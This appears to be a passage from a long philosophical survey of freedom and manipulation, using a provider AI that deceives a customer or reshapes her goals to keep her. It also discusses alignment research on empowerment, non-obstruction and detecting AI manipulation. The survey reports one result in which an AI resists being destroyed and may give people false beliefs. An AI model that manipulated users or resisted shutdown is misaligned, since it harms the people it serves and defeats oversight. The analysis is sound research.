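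Foster also considers a ranking without probabilities, on which menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B if A's best option is at least as good as B's by every set of goals the person may come to have. If there is only one such set, this is the same as comparing the best options. If every possible order of preference is equally likely, Arrow's method can reduce to Pattanaik and Xu's counting. Counting options can therefore be a special case of measuring freedom by goals, when we know nothing about the goals.

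Kreps's theorem also works in the other direction. Suppose a person never minds having more options, and whenever adding an option improves a menu for her, adding it also improves every smaller menu drawn from that one. Barberà and colleagues explain that, with finitely many options, we can find a set of possible preferences that accounts for which added options she values. An observer could therefore learn something about the goals Ana thinks she may have from the options she gives something up to keep open. But several sets of preferences may fit the same behaviour, so the observer could not be sure which set was hers.

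Cote adds that choosing from several options can teach people what they want. If Ana could not spend an evening offline, she might never discover that she enjoys it.

### Empowerment and non-obstruction

Researchers on artificial agents have their own version of option counting, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005 under the name "empowerment". Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, describe it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the states that follow. Channel capacity is the greatest amount of information that a signal can carry from one end of a line to the other. Here the action is the signal, and the measure is how much an observer of the later state could learn about which action the agent took, if she chose among her actions so as to make this amount as large as possible:

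empowerment = max I(action; later state)

where I is the information, in bits, that each of the two gives about the other. If Ana's three actions have three distinct and certain outcomes, her empowerment is log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the provider blocks the switch, it is log2 2, or 1 bit. If the provider processed all requests at random, so that her choice had no effect on the outcome, it would be 0 bits.

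Empowerment has one advantage over counting actions, because a second button that does exactly the same thing as the first adds nothing. But it doesn't measure whether the outcomes are good. Suppose the provider lets departing customers choose between a charge and six weeks without service. Ana now has four possible outcomes, so her empowerment rises to 2 bits, even though the choice of punishments makes her worse off than before.

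A goal-based alternative comes from work on corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it and does not manipulate them. An AI meets the condition of non-obstruction, for a stated set of goals, if turning it on leaves the person able to do at least as well by every goal in the set:

V_g(on) ≥ V_g(off) for every goal g in the set

Here V_g is the person's attainable value, which is how well she would achieve goal g given her options and how she would act, perhaps imperfectly, if she had that goal. The condition is about effects, so an AI without intentions can violate it.

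If the set contains only Ana's actual goals, an AI could satisfy the condition by choosing the best contract for her. With a broad set, it has to leave the final choice to her, because any contract it chose would serve some other goal in the set worse than the contract she would choose if she had that goal. A broad set is useful when designers don't know what people want.

The table applies both measures to the six cases. Non-obstruction is calculated for Ana's original goals.

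| Case | Empowerment with the AI | Attainable value, AI off → on | Obstructed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Force | 1 bit | 10 → 6 | yes |
| 2. Threat | 1.58 bits | 10 → 6 | yes |
| 3. Offer | 1.58 bits | 10 → 11 | no |
| 4. Deception | 1.58 bits | 10 → 6 | yes |
| 5. Change of goals | 1.58 bits | 10 → 10 or 10 → 6 | depends |
| 6. Persuasion | 1.58 bits | 5 → 6 | no |

Ana's empowerment falls only in case 1. The penalty in case 2 changes one of the three outcomes, but all three remain distinct, and the lie in case 4 does not change what her actions would do. On the goal-based measure, the AI obstructs her in both case 2 and case 4.

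Whether the AI has obstructed Ana in Case 5 depends on what it means to act on a goal. If it means still pursuing her original goals after the months of conversation, she would switch and get 10, so the AI has not obstructed her. If it means starting with those goals and then being affected by the conversations, she will stay and get 6, so the AI has obstructed her. The second reading better fits the condition's purpose of excluding manipulation, but it requires a model of how people's goals change.

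The measures can also differ in the other direction. If the provider stops Ana from going without a connection, her empowerment falls to 1 bit, but her attainable value by her original goals is still 10. If we add the offline goals to the set, the provider does obstruct her, because her attainable value by those goals falls from 9 to 5. The AI must leave more options open when the set of goals is wider.

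Non-obstruction also needs a baseline, which is what would happen with the AI off. If the provider's old billing system would have charged Ana 7, an AI that charges her 5 does not obstruct her. The same problem arises in the case of the slave who is beaten every morning, where the baseline is the owner's usual behaviour rather than a switched-off AI.

### An AI that does what people intend

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that helping people do what they intend is not enough to make an AI safe, because the AI can also change what they intend. People form intentions in response to their surroundings, and a powerful AI would be a large part of those surroundings. Mitelut et al. think that most work on AI alignment instead treats human intentions as if they came from outside the system.

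Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI that aims to satisfy someone's preferences can either change the world to fit the preferences or change the preferences to fit what it can easily provide. Unless it has a separate reason not to, it will tend to do whichever is simpler. They expect that, in the long run, the simplest solution will be to reduce people's control over their own goals. The AI would not need to seek power or intend any harm, and a person might feel in control throughout. They argue that evolution has not equipped us to notice this loss, because the feeling of having decided something is a poor guide to what caused the decision.

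Mitelut and colleagues define human agency as the capacity to be an effective actor in the world, which requires both predicting the results of one's actions and being able to change things. Losing agency means losing the power to control one's present and future social, political and economic goals. An interaction preserves agency if it does not reduce this capacity in the future. They therefore want AI systems to evaluate future agency separately from whether preferences are satisfied, and to count any loss of agency as a harm. On this view, an AI that left Ana happily committed to her provider might still have failed her if she could no longer form and pursue a different plan.

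Their simulations use simple artificial agents in place of people. An AI recommends actions and learns by temporal-difference learning, adjusting its estimates of how good actions are as new results come in. The AI is truthful, does not coerce and aims at what the simulated person intends. Even so, small random biases could grow through repeated interaction, and options could drop out of consideration. When the AI could also affect the simulated person's values, those values sometimes changed drastically, even though the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences. One remedy they suggest is a fixed limit on how much an AI may affect values.

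These simulations show that the process is possible in a simple model, but not that real assistants will follow it. Whether AI systems will converge on it also depends on what designers reward. Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems increasingly take over judging long-term agency, because people can't foresee the effects of very capable systems. The drawback is that Ana would then depend on an AI to decide which changes in her goals were acceptable.

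### Power as the number of attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham want an AI to increase human power without knowing what anyone wants. They reject empowerment as the measure because it leaves out goals and people's mistakes. They also avoid London and Heidari's approach because it requires a list of basic capabilities, which they think is hard to compile. In their model, a goal is any set of states of the world in which a person would have what she wants. The AI considers a wide range of such goals and predicts how she would behave with each one.

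Let C_g be the probability that a person would attain goal g from her present situation, reduced somewhat if it would take her a long time. Her power is then

I = log2 Σ C_g^ζ

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so a few reliable goals count for more than many uncertain ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log2 k bits of power. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, she has 1 bit. If she can choose between two coin tosses, each with two further possible outcomes, she has a chance of one half of getting any of the four, and her power is log2 (4 × ¼), which is 0 bits.

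Suppose Ana has four possible goals: to have a fast connection, to have a fast connection with her savings intact, to keep her present provider, and to pay no monthly bill. She can attain all four, so she has 2 bits. The block removes the first two and leaves her with 1 bit. The penalty removes only the second and leaves her with about 1.58 bits, much as it closed a combination of actions for Carter and Kramer. If the AI lies to her that the rival is slow, she won't switch even if she wants a fast connection, so the lie also leaves her with 1 bit. A benefit for staying adds a goal she could not attain before. A true warning can also add to her power, if she would otherwise have pursued some goal by the wrong route.

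Case 5 does not change this sum, because all four goals count equally whichever of them Ana has. An AI that changed only her goals would not have reduced her power. Gains can also make up for losses, which non-obstruction does not allow. If the provider blocks the switch but adds four television packages that each serve a new goal, Ana can attain six goals and has about 2.58 bits, even though she is worse off by the goal she had, which was a fast connection.

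More options are not always better under this measure, because it includes a model of human error. Suppose Ana must find the contract she wants in a list of k equally prominent ones. For each wrong contract, the chance that she picks it is about 1/7.4 of the chance that she picks the right one. Ignoring delays, the figures are as follows.

| Contracts in the list | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Power | Empowerment |
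| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |

An AI that maximized empowerment would show her as many contracts as possible, while one that followed Heitzig and Potham's measure would stop at about six. Gekker and Piggins describe another way a longer menu can be worse. A diner who has never eaten monkfish can ignore it if she chooses her own meal, but may reasonably want it off the menu if her meal is chosen at random.

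To guide an AI that affects many people, Heitzig and Potham combine those people's individual power in a way that protects those who have least. At one setting, for example, no gain to three people who started with 1 bit of power each can make up for reducing a fourth person from 1 bit to 0. The AI then favours actions that lead to more human power in the long run. It does not fully maximize the measure of power, because that measure will almost certainly leave out something important.

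Heitzig and Potham derive several consequences in simple models. The AI would sometimes ask for confirmation, in case an order was a mistake. With a 10 percent error rate and a person who hardly minds waiting, it would ask once and then obey. It would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently remove the help it gives them. This is an odd result for a measure of human power, since people lose the power to get rid of the AI. The AI might also give people false beliefs about each other if the truth would make cooperation harder. Heitzig and Potham suggest an additional penalty for this. Without one, a lie lowers their measure only when it makes goals harder to attain.

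The evidence so far comes mainly from proofs about small models. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), also includes a learning experiment in a gridworld, a simulated environment made of squares. It concludes that such systems might be safer than ones that maximize an external reward, and it calls for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

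### The traffic controller

A thought experiment about traffic lights separates good results from open options more clearly than Ana's case does. A superintelligent traffic controller knows which route a driver will take and times the lights to make that route faster and safer and all the others slower. Her usual trip now takes 15 minutes instead of 20, but the other routes would take 40 instead of 25. In a harsher version, any other route would leave her stuck permanently, but she never finds out because she never takes one.

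If freedom depends only on results, the driver has lost no freedom in either version and has gained 5 minutes. If it depends on the options she could have used, she has lost a little freedom in the first version and nearly all of it in the second.

Whether the controller satisfies non-obstruction depends on what we hold fixed. If the driver had wanted to go to the beach, the controller would have predicted this and cleared the road to the beach instead, so she would have done well by that goal too. By this reasoning, the controller obstructs no goal, even in the harsher version. But if we hold the lights fixed as they are this morning, she would do badly by every goal that requires another road.

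Kreps's argument is a reason to hold the lights fixed, since the driver may change her mind after the controller has set them. The prediction may also be wrong. If it is wrong one day in a hundred, the first version delays her on three or four days a year and saves her time on the others, so she still benefits overall. In the second version, she should expect to be stuck permanently within a few months.

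*Defining Freedom* offers a measure that fits this difference. It compares a person's situation to a landscape in which height represents how well she is doing, and measures her freedom by how many directions she can go without falling off a cliff. Slower routes are shallow dips, while a route that traps her is a cliff. By this measure, the driver in the harsher version is better off than before but much less free. However, the landscape consists of her own preferences, so an AI could flatten it by making her care less about everything, and she would then count as freer. Berlin's contented prisoner raises the same problem. One reply to the essay also notes that in a completely flat landscape nothing would determine her decisions.

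If the controller never errs and the driver never changes her mind, neither Kreps's argument nor the risk of a mistake gives her a reason to object. Someone who still thinks she has lost freedom must value open options for their own sake or object, as Pettit would, to the controller's power to trap her. The first objection would apply equally if a landslide had closed the other roads, but Pettit's would not, because a landslide is not an agent that could decide to close her road too.

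## Manipulation, which leaves the options open

In case 4 the provider's AI lies to Ana about the rival, and in case 5 it talks to her until she would rather stay. Neither is a threat, because the AI attaches no penalty to switching. Counting Ana's options wouldn't detect the influence either, because she keeps the same three options with the same real consequences. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals." The AI does this to Ana's decision in case 4 and to her goals in case 5.

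The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists everyday tactics. In its example, Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, she plans to do another, and he has failed to convince her with reasons. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgment, nag her, or let her know that he will sulk. The provider's AI could try any of these on Ana. A definition that covers all these tactics but excludes honest advice is hard to find.

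### Hidden influence and bypassed reason

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits framing effects. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 percent survive it than if they hear that 10 percent die, and a patient may never notice that the wording influenced her choice. The definition doesn't fit nagging, because a teenager who asks for a new phone every evening hides neither the influence nor its purpose.

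Some writers therefore require only that the manipulator hide his intention. This fits Shakespeare's Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while plotting to destroy him, but not the teenager, whose intention is as plain as his method. Gregory Whitfield requires even less, only that the manipulator be able to plausibly deny his intention. But nagging may still be manipulative when nobody could plausibly deny its purpose.

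Another idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. If a message that flashed by too quickly to notice could make people buy a drink, it would influence them without any deliberation. (Real subliminal advertising is almost certainly much weaker than its reputation.) Taken literally, though, this definition excludes all of Irving's tactics, because Tonya still deliberates. We could loosen it to cover any non-rational influence on deliberation, but then it includes too much. It would cover showing a smoker a graphic picture of what smoking does, which may tell him nothing new, and dressing up for an interview, which gives hardly any evidence of what a candidate is like on other days. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) adds the case of testimony. We often believe what people tell us without consciously reasoning about it, and they are not usually manipulating us. If we reply that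 appeals to emotion can be rational, we have to say which ones are, and that is close to the question we started with.

Massimo Renzo (2025) argues that manipulators exploit a person's ability to respond to reasons rather than bypass her reason. They use this ability to make her respond badly, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. This describes case 4 well, since the AI relies on Ana to reason correctly from its lie to the conclusion that she should stay. It also covers the AI that knows of a real hidden cost but uses an unrelated lie to get her to stay, because she is then right to stay but does so for the wrong reason. It remains unclear which reasons count, for instance whether they depend on Ana's own goals or on what would be good for her whatever her goals are.

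### Faulty states of mind and pressure

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something less relevant, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Iago produces all of these in Othello, and a guilt trip produces guilt that is excessive or out of place. The account applies less easily to peer pressure, because a boy who smokes so that his friends won't shun him may be right that they otherwise would.

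Its defenders also disagree about whose standards to use. Claudia Mills holds that the manipulator must regard the reasons he offers as bad, while Jason Hanna uses an objective standard. Suppose the AI believes the rival is excellent and tells Ana that it is poor, but the rival really is poor. The AI has manipulated Ana by Mills's standard, but her belief isn't faulty by an objective one. The objective standard is easier for an inspector to apply, because he can check the rival's service but not what the AI believed. Neither standard helps much in case 5, because a wish to stay with a provider can't be false. We would first have to know which wishes are proper for Ana to have.

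Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if she refuses a drug. She isn't convinced she needs it and could refuse, but she agrees because refusing would be awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King place this kind of manipulation between persuasion and coercion on a scale of control. Treating manipulation as pressure accounts for nagging and peer pressure, but not for the lie in case 4, which puts no pressure on Ana.

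Pressure also gives a reason to doubt that manipulation always leaves the options open. Suppose the AI will pester Ana for months if she leaves, which lowers the value of switching by 5 points, to 5, while staying is worth 6. The AI has closed the combination of switching and being left in peace, which is the kind of combination Carter and Kramer count. If it makes the pestering conditional on her leaving and lets her know, this is case 2 with a different penalty. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver distinguish such pressure from coercion only by its strength, since they think coercion requires an incentive that no rational person could be expected to resist.

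| Influence on Ana | Hidden? | Bypasses deliberation? | Induces a faulty state? | Exerts pressure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lie about the rival (case 4) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Months of friendly conversation (case 5) | if she doesn't know the purpose | perhaps in part | if the new goal is faulty | no |
| Pestering | no | no | no | yes |
| True warning (case 6) | no | no | no | no |

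Joel Rudinow, and later Mandava and Millum, combine the accounts, so that manipulation may consist of either deception or some kinds of pressure. This covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. In 2025 Noggle suggested that both work by inducing a mistake. Pressure does so when the target gives in against her own better judgment, perhaps because resisting has become tiresome. If the pestering takes only 2 points off the value of switching, switching is still Ana's best option at 8 points, so giving in is a mistake and the AI has manipulated her. But if it takes off 5, giving in is her best option, and Noggle's account seems to imply that the stronger pressure does not manipulate her, unless something else about her choice is mistaken.

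Shlomo Cohen (2025) gives up the search for necessary and sufficient conditions. He thinks that calling an influence manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism. Influences fit this picture to different degrees, so manipulation has no sharp boundary. The fit is closer if the influence exploits psychological weaknesses, is not transparent, or has effects the person doesn't want. Anne Barnhill thinks that for many practical purposes we can set the definition aside, identify the feature that prompted the complaint, and ask whether influence of that sort is objectionable. A regulator might find this more useful than deciding whether the pestering is "really" manipulation.

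### What is wrong with manipulating someone

The lie in case 4 leaves Ana 4 points worse off, but harm can't be the whole objection, because people also object to being manipulated for their own good. A more common explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy. Sarah Buss replies that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much manipulation is benign, including much of the manipulation in courtship. Manipulation even seems to support autonomy in some cases. Suppose Tonya has decided, after careful thought, to leave an abusive partner, and Irving uses a manipulative trick to stop her from going back. He helps her keep to her own decision, though it would still have been better to find another way.

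Mills thinks that manipulators offer whatever reasons will work, good or bad. Renzo adds that a manipulator makes a person's own reasoning serve an end the manipulator has chosen for her, even if that end is her happiness. This comes close to Garnett's idea of subjection to a foreign will, and it would explain why Tonya might resent Irving's help. Sophie Gibert, by contrast, argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, and that we need no separate theory of why manipulation is wrong.

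Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. An interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden seems justified. Marcia Baron has defended a plausible view that there is a presumption against manipulation. The presumption doesn't apply in some settings, such as bluffing in a game, and elsewhere stronger considerations may outweigh it.

### Recent definitions for AI

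AI researchers have mostly adapted these accounts. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) cites an earlier definition of manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without her full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with honest, rational argument that leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs. Read literally, the report's definition might count even the true warning in case 6 as manipulation, because hardly anyone fully understands why a chatbot produced one answer rather than another.

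*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgments. Secrecy is typical but not essential, so an open guilt trip can count as manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which builds on El-Sayed and colleagues, counts influence as manipulation only if the influencer deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. It distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts the decisions open to someone, and from nudging, which changes how their choices are arranged.

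*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents by the process that changes the target's decision. A persuader supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into account. A deceiver also has to work out what the target can't check, and keep a false story consistent. A coercer makes threats and makes the target's options worse. The paper doesn't treat manipulation as a separate category, so the friendly conversations in case 5 might count as persuasion if they contained no falsehood. *Inter-Agent Influence* also describes the persuaded agent as one that comes to prefer the requested action. That alone can't distinguish persuasion, because Ana also comes to prefer staying when she is threatened in case 2 and when she is lied to in case 4. An agent could also combine these processes, for instance by using deception and coercion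 together to make its target believe it has no alternative.

According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), current frameworks don't reliably distinguish helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation. This is partly because different parties may be behind the influence. Someone may use an AI agent against other people, the agent may steer its own user, or an attacker may have taken it over. Advertisers, developers and platform operators can also shape its behaviour through contracts, default settings and commercial incentives. Ana's provider, which belongs in this last group, could reward its AI for renewals without anyone there deciding to manipulate her. This is a problem for definitions that require a deliberate act.

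### Looking for manipulation without a manipulator's mind

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Micah Carroll and colleagues describe possible definitions of manipulation in terms of four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They discuss how to test for each in a system whose designers did not intend it to manipulate anyone.

An AI has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward the AI receives in training. One can find incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For the provider's AI, a path might run from its messages to Ana's goals, from her goals to her renewal, and from the renewal to the AI's reward. Such a path would give the AI an incentive to influence her goals. An AI rewarded over a long period has more opportunity to do this than one rewarded for a single exchange. A recommendation system, for example, can't make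 someone addicted in one step. Designers could try to remove or hide the incentive, for instance by training the AI on a model in which its messages don't affect what customers want.

An AI with an incentive to manipulate may not do so, because it may never have learned to act on that incentive. A language model may also manipulate without any incentive, by imitating manipulative passages in novels. The diagram may also fail to match how the AI represents the world. If the AI doesn't separate Ana's goals from her beliefs, its planning may not look like planning to influence a mind, even when it does influence hers.

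Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about the system's moral status and does not relieve its designers of responsibility. One definition, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, counts an action as intended, roughly, if the system performed it, could have done something else, and expected it to serve the system's objective at least as well as any alternative. The last condition is hard to check in a language model because it is hard to find the model's expectations inside it. We can instead test the system's behaviour by changing an action's consequences and seeing whether the system adapts. For example, we could give the provider's AI simulated customers who become more likely to leave the friendlier it is. If it becomes curt once it has had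 a chance to notice this, it was probably being friendly to keep customers; otherwise, its friendliness was probably a habit.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change her. The simplest test is to ask her, but she may be mistaken, and the question may prompt her to agree that something happened. An indirect test is whether she understands the system well enough to predict it, for example whether Ana could guess which facts about the rival it leaves out. It is also unclear what she must be unaware of, since she might know that an AI is advising her but not what its developers rewarded. Carroll and colleagues suggest that someone who knows about an influence is persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't. Pestering would then be coercion if Ana resented it, no matter how weak or strong it was.

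We count the AI's action as harmful if Ana would have been better off without it. In case 4, she would have been better off by 4 points. Changes in what she wants are harder to assess. If we compare her with how she was at the start, every significant change counts as harm, including changes caused by what she learned from the news. Some researchers instead estimate how people would have changed without the system, but "without the system" is ambiguous. For a social media feed, it might mean posts in random order, posts in date order, or a competitor's feed. And if people would have become more polarized anyway, it isn't clear why we should judge the system against that outcome.

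Leaving out one of the features can make the definition too broad. If the definition doesn't require intent, an AI that once did something covert, harmful and rewarding while trying out actions at random would count as a manipulator. If it doesn't require harm, software that chooses maths exercises to change what students believe about mathematics might count too. Michael Klenk's account keeps a mental element without requiring a plan to mislead. On his account, manipulators don't care whether their method reveals reasons to the person they influence. An algorithm that tries many messages and keeps whichever retains the most customers works this way. On a related proposal, the carelessness lies with the designers, who took too little care to prevent manipulative messages.

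### Petrov's breakfast

One definition of freedom, found in work on corrigibility, takes manipulation into account. A person does something freely if the external world doesn't constrain her and nothing outside her manipulates her values or controls her thinking to rule out certain outcomes. By this definition, Ana is unfree in case 1 because of an external constraint, in case 4 because the AI controlled her thinking, and in case 5 because it manipulated her values.

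The idea behind it is that mental obstacles resemble physical ones. In a simple example, a woman walks around a grid planting flags wherever she likes, and a robot shares the grid. She may want any square, so the robot must guess where she is going and keep out of her way. Likewise, a lie about the rival is an obstacle to Ana getting the contract she wants, and a stream of true remarks can be one too if it keeps her attention off the price. To talk to her without getting in her way, an AI must guess what she is trying to think about.

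This definition of freedom uses the word "manipulates", so it still needs an account of manipulation. The same work proposes defining manipulation as disempowerment, but this is much broader than ordinary usage, since it would count handcuffing someone as manipulation. The proposal also leaves open whether an AI manipulates Ana by telling her relevant facts if it can predict exactly what she will do with them.

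Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, takes up this last question in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw satellite reports of five incoming nuclear missiles and decided not to pass them on, which may have prevented a nuclear war. Armstrong considers six versions of the story:

1. The incident as it happened.
2. The incident is still going on, and Petrov hasn't decided yet.
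3. The incident is over, but we don't know what he decided.
4. We know that he would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge.
5. Someone deliberately gave him porridge in order to determine his decision.
6. A man with a gun forced him not to pass on the report.

The first and third versions differ only in what we know, and Petrov's freedom shouldn't depend on what someone else knows. The first and second differ only in when we consider the decision, so if it is free while he is making it, it is still free when we look back on it. The fourth version is more troubling because it identifies a specific cause, but it still only adds to our knowledge. Armstrong calls the fifth version manipulation and the sixth coercion. He observes that Petrov can still choose in the sixth, between keeping quiet and dying, so the problem there must be his circumstances rather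 than his ability to choose.

Armstrong thinks coercion is probably easier to define than manipulation, because we feel our options narrow. That is true of the gunman's victim, but the slave and the addict are harder cases, since whether their options have narrowed depends on the baseline. Armstrong also notes that people may not realise their options are narrowing, and he classes that as manipulation.

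Armstrong's main claim is that foreknowledge alone does not make an act manipulative. An AI butler isn't manipulating Petrov if it serves him eggs without knowing what they will lead to, and in Armstrong's view, knowing would not change that. The butler can't avoid influencing Petrov anyway, because leaving him hungry would also have effects. Armstrong therefore suggests that the AI should be indifferent to its effect on Petrov's decision. It may know how breakfast will affect the decision, but it shouldn't take that into account when choosing what to serve.

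One commenter objects that knowledge makes a difference. Someone who gives a child a real weapon that looks like a water pistol is responsible for the deaths that follow, and more so if he foresaw them. But being responsible for an outcome is different from steering someone towards it, and a butler who foresees a war and serves eggs anyway might be reckless without being manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also has a good argument for Armstrong's distinction. Passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't permit a man to bump a rival out of the door on purpose to make him late for a job interview. Similarly, the fact that some influence may be inevitable doesn't make every deliberate use of it acceptable.

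Indifference removes good motives along with bad ones. An AI that ignored its effect on whether Ana switches would have no reason to lie about the rival to keep her, but it would also have no reason to mention the hidden cost to save her from a bad choice. Another commenter would let the butler take its influence into account, provided it explains to Petrov how breakfast will affect him, so that he can resist if he wants to. How well this works depends on how much of the explanation he can follow. A third commenter thinks a good AI should give Petrov porridge, since it prevents a war. Armstrong agrees that saving the world is a good result but still values some protection from manipulation.

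### Blue shoes

A commenter in the same discussion proposes a test: an AI manipulates someone if it steers her to the same act whatever her preferences were. If she asks it for help choosing shoes and would end up with blue ones no matter which shoes she liked at the start, the AI is probably manipulating her. A non-manipulative AI would increase her knowledge and let her act on her own preferences.

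To apply the test to Ana, we can imagine another customer who values the rival at 15 instead of 10 but still values staying at 6. Suppose the lie in case 4 invents faults that would lower any customer's value for the rival by 8. In a second version of the lie, the AI invents as many faults as it needs to make each customer stay. In case 5, it keeps talking until the customer would rather stay, however long that takes.

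| Case | Ana, who values the rival at 10 | Someone who values it at 15 | Manipulation by this test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Force | stays | stays | yes |
| 2. Threat | stays (6 against 3) | switches (8 against 6) | no |
| 3. Offer | stays (11 against 10) | switches (15 against 11) | no |
| 4a. The same lie for everyone | stays (6 against 2) | switches (7 against 6) | no |
| 4b. A lie fitted to each customer | stays | stays | yes |
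| 5. Change of goals | stays | stays | yes |
| 6. Persuasion | stays (6 against 5) | switches (10 against 6) | no |

The test correctly classifies the truth in case 6 as not manipulative, since someone who valued the rival enough would still switch. But the same is true of the threat in case 2, so the test does not capture coercion. A much larger penalty would keep both customers, and the AI would then count as manipulating them, although it would only be making a stronger threat. The standard lie in 4a also does not count as manipulation under the test, though most people would call it manipulative. The test detects an AI that adjusts its methods until it gets the result it wants, whether those methods are lies or locked accounts.

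A reply in the discussion raises a different problem. If a shop assistant truthfully tells every customer that only blue shoes are in stock, everyone who buys shoes buys blue ones, but the assistant isn't manipulating anybody. We could answer that the stock would have limited the customers' choice even if he had kept quiet, so we should test for what the influencer adds, which again requires a baseline. Another reply is that a skilled manipulator could also interfere with our ability to imagine how we would have acted with other preferences, so we would never notice the steering. The commenter who proposed the test accepts that it isn't foolproof and offers it only as the best way he has found to think about the subject.

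That may be enough for people but not for training an AI. If designers penalize only what they have defined as manipulation, a capable system may find methods they forgot to include. An online proposal, *information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, instead rewards the AI for making what happens depend causally on what people want. The designers would train it across many ways people might have behaved. The provider's AI would then be rewarded for making Ana's wishes determine whether she stays, not simply for keeping her. The reward would also have to specify the direction of the connection, because an AI that gave every customer the opposite of what she wanted would make the outcome depend on her wishes just as reliably.

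As with non-obstruction, the result of the blue shoes test in case 5 depends on which of Ana's goals we use. The AI fails if we vary the goals she had before the conversations, because she would stay no matter what those goals were. It passes if we vary the goals she has afterwards.

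## Which goals count when influence changes them

In case 5, Ana loses 4 points by her old goals and gains 2 by her new ones, and she may sincerely say she is glad she stayed.

There is also a case for using the goals Ana would have had after those months if the AI had said nothing, or the goals she would have if she could think for as long as she liked with all the facts. Suppose that without the AI she would have taken up video editing, which would have made a fast connection worth more to her. Suppose also that long reflection would have convinced her that speed matters less than she thought and that dealing with a familiar company matters more.

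| Goals used | Staying | Switching | Effect of the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the influence | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| After the influence | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| Had the AI done nothing | 6 | 14 | −8 |
| After ideal reflection | 9 | 8 | +1 |

Ana has the same contract in every row, so we can't say whether the AI harmed her until we choose one.

### A model in which goals can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step to collect reward. The model has states of the world, actions, the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and a rule that gives each step a reward. The paper replaces the single rule with a family of rules, one for each "cognitive state" θ that a person might be in. A cognitive state includes the person's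 goals, beliefs and moods, and the AI's actions can change it as well as the world. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving at s′, as a person in cognitive state θ would judge it.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently rates being shown them at −100. If the system shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100, and if the system stops, he changes back. The present Bob wants the system never to show them, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob wants it always to show them, even if he ceases to be one. Nothing the system can do is best by both sets of ratings, and they call such a situation normatively ambiguous.

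Most people would side with the present Bob. But if the system offered language lessons, which he found dreary at first and later loved, many would side with the later Bob, even though the numbers could be the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a case may not be enough to determine what the AI should do. This is a serious difficulty for any definition that uses only goals and options, because both stories have the same goals and options.

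### Old goals and new goals

The best reason for using Ana's old goals is that the AI did not influence them. If later changes to her goals don't count, the AI also seems to have nothing to gain by causing them. Case 5 is wrong by this standard. The standard also requires less knowledge than the others, because designers need to find out what she wants at only one date, though this includes what she would want in situations she has never considered.

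The standard works badly for people who have good reason to change. Charlie uses a therapy chatbot, and when its developers record his preferences, he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves those preferences will encourage the patterns, even if he would have come to question them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he stops believing the theories by chance, it will lead him back to them. Asking Bob again every year what he wants may not help, because he may repeat that he wants to stay as he is.

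An AI that serves someone's old goals may even have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and score every further step at −10. By his original goals, the assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there, because those goals give his later misery no weight.

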